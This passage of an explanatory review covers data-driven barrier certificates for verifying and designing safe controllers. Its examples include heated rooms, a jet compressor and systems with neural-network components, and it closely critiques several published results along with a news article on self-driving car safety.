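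For the three-room run, the same comparison takes 21 independent runs of 15 minutes from random starting temperatures. If all of them stay safe, the average safety probability is at least 0.80 with 99% confidence, because 0.8²¹ is below 0.01. This takes 63 transitions instead of 2.4 billion. The larger sample gives a bound for every starting state in the initial set, including rare bad ones that an average would hide. Whether that is worth the extra data depends on how likely such states are and how much harm they could do.

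Wu and colleagues note that, for systems with noise, the guarantees of scenario methods usually hold only up to a fixed horizon. They prove that a system can stay safe forever with positive probability only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push it out of. They first compute such a region, then use sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching it safely within a fixed number of steps. Computing the region requires knowing the system's equations and a bound on the disturbances.

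## Designing controllers, and systems with learned components

So far the engineer has checked whether a given system is safe, but often the engineer can also choose the controller, the rule that sets an input u (such as a heater's power) from the current state x. A *control barrier certificate* is a barrier certificate found together with a controller that makes it valid.

### One program for the certificate and the controller

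Salamati and colleagues write the controller as a polynomial P(x) with unknown coefficients. They search for these coefficients and those of B in a single SCP.

The obvious approach is to impose the third barrier condition with P(x) as the input. But nobody can record how the system responds to a controller that doesn't exist yet. The unknown coefficients of B would also multiply those of P, so the program would not be convex. Salamati and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling states and inputs together. At every pair of a state x and a permitted input u, they require

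(expected value of B at the next state) + u − P(x) ≤ B(x) + c.

The engineer can collect these data before choosing a controller. Both sets of coefficients enter linearly. Once the controller runs, u equals P(x), so the extra term u − P(x) is zero and the condition reduces to the ordinary third condition. The bound 1 − (1 + cH)/λ then holds for the controlled system. With several inputs, the condition contains one such term for each input. Further constraints keep P(x) within the permitted range.

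The margin condition is the same as before, except that the samples must now cover the inputs as well as the states. Each input adds a dimension, so more samples are needed.

### A room with a heater

The example is a room that loses heat to surroundings at 15 °C and has a heater whose power ranges from 0 to 1. The room starts between 22 and 23 °C and has to stay between 17.5 and 27 °C for 60 steps of five minutes. B and P are both polynomials of degree four.

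Salamati and colleagues sampled N = 1.5 million pairs of a temperature and an input, with N̂ = 833,330 successors for each, or about 1.25 trillion transitions in total. K* was −0.41, and the final sum was −0.164. They conclude with 95% confidence that the safety probability is at least 0.80. They also simulated 10,000 runs with the controller, and all stayed safe.

Salamati and colleagues repeated the calculation with different numbers of samples, and for a required safety probability of 0.90 as well as 0.80.

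| Sampled pairs | L × distance | K* for 0.80 | Sum for 0.80 | K* for 0.90 | Sum for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | −0.48 | 9.02 | −0.45 | 9.05 |
| 10,000 | 3 | −0.42 | 2.58 | 0.09 | 3.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.952 | −0.43 | 0.522 | 1.37 | 2.32 |
| 1.5 million | 0.246 | −0.41 | −0.164 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| 3 million | 0.174 | −0.35 | −0.176 | 2.09 | 2.26 |

For 0.80, the check still fails at 100,000 samples and passes at 1.5 million. For 0.90, it fails at every sample size, and more samples alone would not help, although Salamati and colleagues comment that a higher safety probability requires more samples. K* for 0.90 is itself positive from 10,000 samples on, and adding samples to a data set only adds constraints, which cannot lower K*. The engineer would have to change something else, such as the template or the allowance δ.

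### Problems with the heater result

The controller printed in both the preprint and the journal version cannot be right. At 22 °C it gives an input of about 6.3, although the maximum is 1. A heater that could deliver this much power would push the room past 27 °C within 15 minutes. With K* = −0.41, the constraints on the input would keep P(x) between 0.41 and 0.59 at every sampled temperature.

A misprint would be harmless, but a more serious problem is that the certificate's condition has to hold for every permitted input, not just for the one the controller chooses. Since P(x) and u both lie between 0 and 1, P(x) − u is at most 1, so B can rise by at most c + 1 per step on average whatever the heater does. The barrier argument then gives a safety bound for every controller, including bad ones. With the published values c = 16.04 and λ = 4817, the bound is 1 − (1 + 17.04 × 60)/4817, or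 about 0.79.

That is impossible, because an unheated room cools from 22 to 17.5 °C in a little over two hours, so no function can meet the stated conditions with these constants. The published certificate violates them. With the heater off at 20 °C, its value rises from about 447 to 611 in one step, but the condition allows a rise of about 17. The estimate L = 12 is also far too low, because at 17.5 °C and half power, the constraint that contains the dynamics changes by several hundred per degree.

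The published function works as an ordinary barrier certificate if the heater runs at half power. Under the room equations, the function's expected value then rises by at most about 4.2 per step, which gives a safety probability of about 0.95. A safety probability of 0.90 was therefore achievable, and the failures in the table come from the method, not the room.

The 10,000 safe runs don't show that the certificate is valid, because the task is easy. The room settles near 20.5 °C at constant half power and near 24.3 °C at full power, both well inside the comfortable range. A simulation that capped the printed controller's output at 1 would have run the heater at full power and stayed safe.

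A simpler way to use the theory is to design the controller by any method, hold it fixed, and verify the controlled system with fresh samples. This no longer combines design and verification in a single program, but the condition has to hold only for the inputs that the controller uses.

### One certificate per region

Nejati and Zamani need no extra term, because they allow only finitely many inputs and observe the effect of each at every sampled state. At each state, at least one of these inputs must not increase the certificate. Their method applies to systems without noise and uses the grid guarantee from the previous section.

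One polynomial may not fit the whole state set, so they also divide X into regions and give each region its own certificate. When the system moves from one region to another, the new region's certificate at the next state must not exceed the old region's certificate at the current state. Every region's unsafe threshold must also lie above every region's initial threshold. The certificate value then never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts below the initial thresholds cannot reach an unsafe state.

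The controller is a lookup table of the inputs that worked at each sampled state. The software finds the sample nearest the measured state and applies one of that sample's stored inputs. The Lipschitz constant is meant to guarantee that an input that works at the sample also works nearby.

Nejati and Zamani tested this on a model of a jet engine compressor with 21 possible inputs and two state variables, mass flow (x₁) and pressure (x₂). They used 40,000 grid points, or 840,000 transitions. A single certificate failed, with an optimal value of 0.0008. When they split the state set at x₁ = 0 and kept the same type of polynomial, the optimal value fell to −0.0126. The final sum was −0.0033, so the check passed. Solving the program took 20 seconds, and a simulated run of 100 steps stayed safe.

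This result has a problem too. The conditions contain no constant c, so, as in the lane example with c = 0, they cannot hold with any margin at the state where the certificate is lowest. Yet a final sum of −0.0033 means that at every state some input lowers the certificate by at least 0.0033. The published coefficients fail, for example, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where every permitted input raises the certificate by at least 0.010.

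The single certificate's optimal value is just above zero, about what this argument predicts. The negative value for two regions may come from the wording of the condition, which, read literally, also holds if one names a region that the next state does not enter. Adding a constant c and a finite horizon would fix the theory but not this certificate, because its initial and unsafe thresholds are only 0.0104 apart and a single rise of 0.010 would use up almost all of that gap.

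### Requirements beyond safety

A car that never moves satisfies a safety requirement, so engineers may also want it to reach a destination while avoiding obstacles. Samari and colleagues describe *finite abstractions*, a form of the cell-based alternative to certificates that can handle such tasks. The engineer treats each cell as one state of a simplified system and records which cells can follow which. Standard algorithms from computer science can then search this finite system for a controller.

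The transitions can come from data and a Lipschitz constant. In the lane example without wind, suppose the cells are 10 centimetres wide and centred on multiples of 10 centimetres. A car observed at 1 metre moves to 0.9 metres. If f has Lipschitz constant 0.9, every car within 5 centimetres of 1 metre ends up within 4.5 centimetres of 0.9 metres, so the whole cell moves into the cell around 0.9. The cell around 0.5 metres moves to between 0.405 and 0.495 metres, which overlaps the cells around 0.4 and 0.5, so the abstraction has to allow both as successors.

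When the system is noisy, the abstraction records the probability of each transition, or a range for it. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state and input variables, which is the main reason researchers turned to certificates.

Ajeleye and Zamani (2024), in *Data-Driven Controller Synthesis via Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates With Formal Guarantees*, extended certificates to some of these richer requirements. Their certificates limit how often an event may happen. For instance, a room may exceed 25 °C at most three times. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, tracks progress on the requirement, and a counter records the events. The method looks for a separate function for each combination of automaton state and count. These functions must be low at the start and high once the count exceeds the limit, and at every step some input must keep the value from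 rising.

Ajeleye and Zamani applied the method to a model of three connected tanks. They offer a 100% guarantee, but assume noise-free data and a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Assuming a known bound is more careful than treating an estimate of L as certain. But their conditions also lack a constant c, so the margin condition has the same problem as for the jet engine.

### A neural network inside the system

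Many modern controllers are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. The verification theorems don't require the system to follow short equations. If a network steers a car, the network and the car together form one unknown system, and the engineer can sample its next states without access to the network's weights.

This follows from the theorems, but the worked examples don't demonstrate it. The rooms, the BMW model, the jet engine and the tanks all follow a few explicit equations, and none contains a neural network. At least three conditions must hold for the theorems to apply to a system that contains one.

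The first is a usable bound on L. Suppose a network steers the car in the lane example, and its correction can change by as much as 10 centimetres when the offset changes by 1 centimetre. L could then be as high as 48 instead of 0.76. With a margin of 0.1, each sample would cover only about 2 millimetres on either side instead of 13 centimetres. Covering the same range would take 63 times as many samples in one dimension and about 250,000 times as many in three. A network that switches abruptly between braking and not braking may have no finite L.

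The state must also be measurable and have few variables. It must include everything that affects the next step, including any memory the network keeps. A camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, far too many for a grid. Replacing the image with the car's position and speed helps only if these determine the network's output. If glare also matters, the same position and speed can lead to different behaviour. Treating glare as noise doesn't solve this, because the theorems assume that disturbances are independent at each step, and glare can last for minutes.

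In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers for Partially-Observable Systems with Unknown Models*, Jahanshahi and Zamani do not require exact measurements of the state. They assume that an estimator computes the state from the available measurements and that the engineer knows an upper bound on its error. The estimator's equations may be unknown. However, such a bound would be hard to prove for a network that estimates distances from camera images.

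Finally, the certificate is established only for the network as it was at certification, because retraining creates a different system. It can still hold after a small change if the engineer can bound the size of that change. In the lane example with B(x) = x² and offsets up to 2 metres, moving the next position by at most 1 centimetre raises B by at most about 0.04, and a large enough margin could cover that increase. Without such a bound, the engineer has to collect new data, though it makes sense to test the old certificate first.

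For a large network, the whole-trajectory method of Rickard and colleagues is probably more realistic, because it needs no bound on L. But its guarantee also covers only the version of the network that produced the trajectories.

### Neural networks as certificates

Zamani has also used neural networks to find certificates. In *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, Anand and Zamani (2023) replaced the polynomials for the certificate and the controller with neural networks and trained both networks together on samples from the unknown system. Networks can approximate any continuous function, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a suitable polynomial form.

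Anand and Zamani build a *validity condition* into the training to cover the states between the samples. This condition works like the margin condition. The training also limits how steep the networks can become. If training ends with the validity condition satisfied, the certificate needs no separate verification.

This controls the steepness of the two trained networks but not of the unknown system, so the engineer still needs prior knowledge of the dynamics. Anand and Zamani also choose and train the networks themselves, so their result is not evidence that the method can certify a large network that someone else has already built into a car.

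By contrast, the Gaussian-process method that Zamani developed with Jagtap and Pappas learns the dynamics, not the certificate.

### Self-driving cars and Newton's laws

In the undated University of Colorado Boulder article *Toward safer self-driving cars*, Zamani says that "existing autonomy software are not formally proven to work all the time." Manufacturers add code for each new situation, and Zamani says some vehicles now have more than 100 million lines. Using illustrative rather than measured percentages, Zamani adds that even if 98 percent of the problem is solved, the remaining 2 percent "is still enormous" because cars drive millions of miles every day.

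Zamani's example is that Waymo's taxis sometimes get stuck and need help from a remote operator, which a safety certificate alone would not prevent.

The article describes a project, funded by the European Research Council, that relies on known physics. "These are Newton's laws," Zamani says, and the team can use them to calculate how long a car takes to stop once it detects an obstacle. The team is working on lane changes. Zamani says the team has proved its software formally correct and plans to test it in a detailed driving simulator. The calculations are demanding at a busy intersection, so the team is also exploring neural networks as a way to make them more scalable.

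In 2022, Zamani argued for skipping the model because a complete description of a car is too hard to build and analyse. The two positions are compatible, since a lane change requires only a model of how the car moves, not of every component. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 40 metres, whatever software runs inside it. Physical limits on speed and acceleration can also help supply the bound on L that the data-driven method lacks. The article doesn't discuss combining the two approaches.

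The stopping calculation begins only "once it detects an obstacle", and Newton's laws do not determine whether a camera and a neural network will recognize a pedestrian in the rain. A proof about lane changes has to assume that detection works or include a justified limit on its errors. The braking rate also depends on the tyres and the road, so someone still has to measure it.
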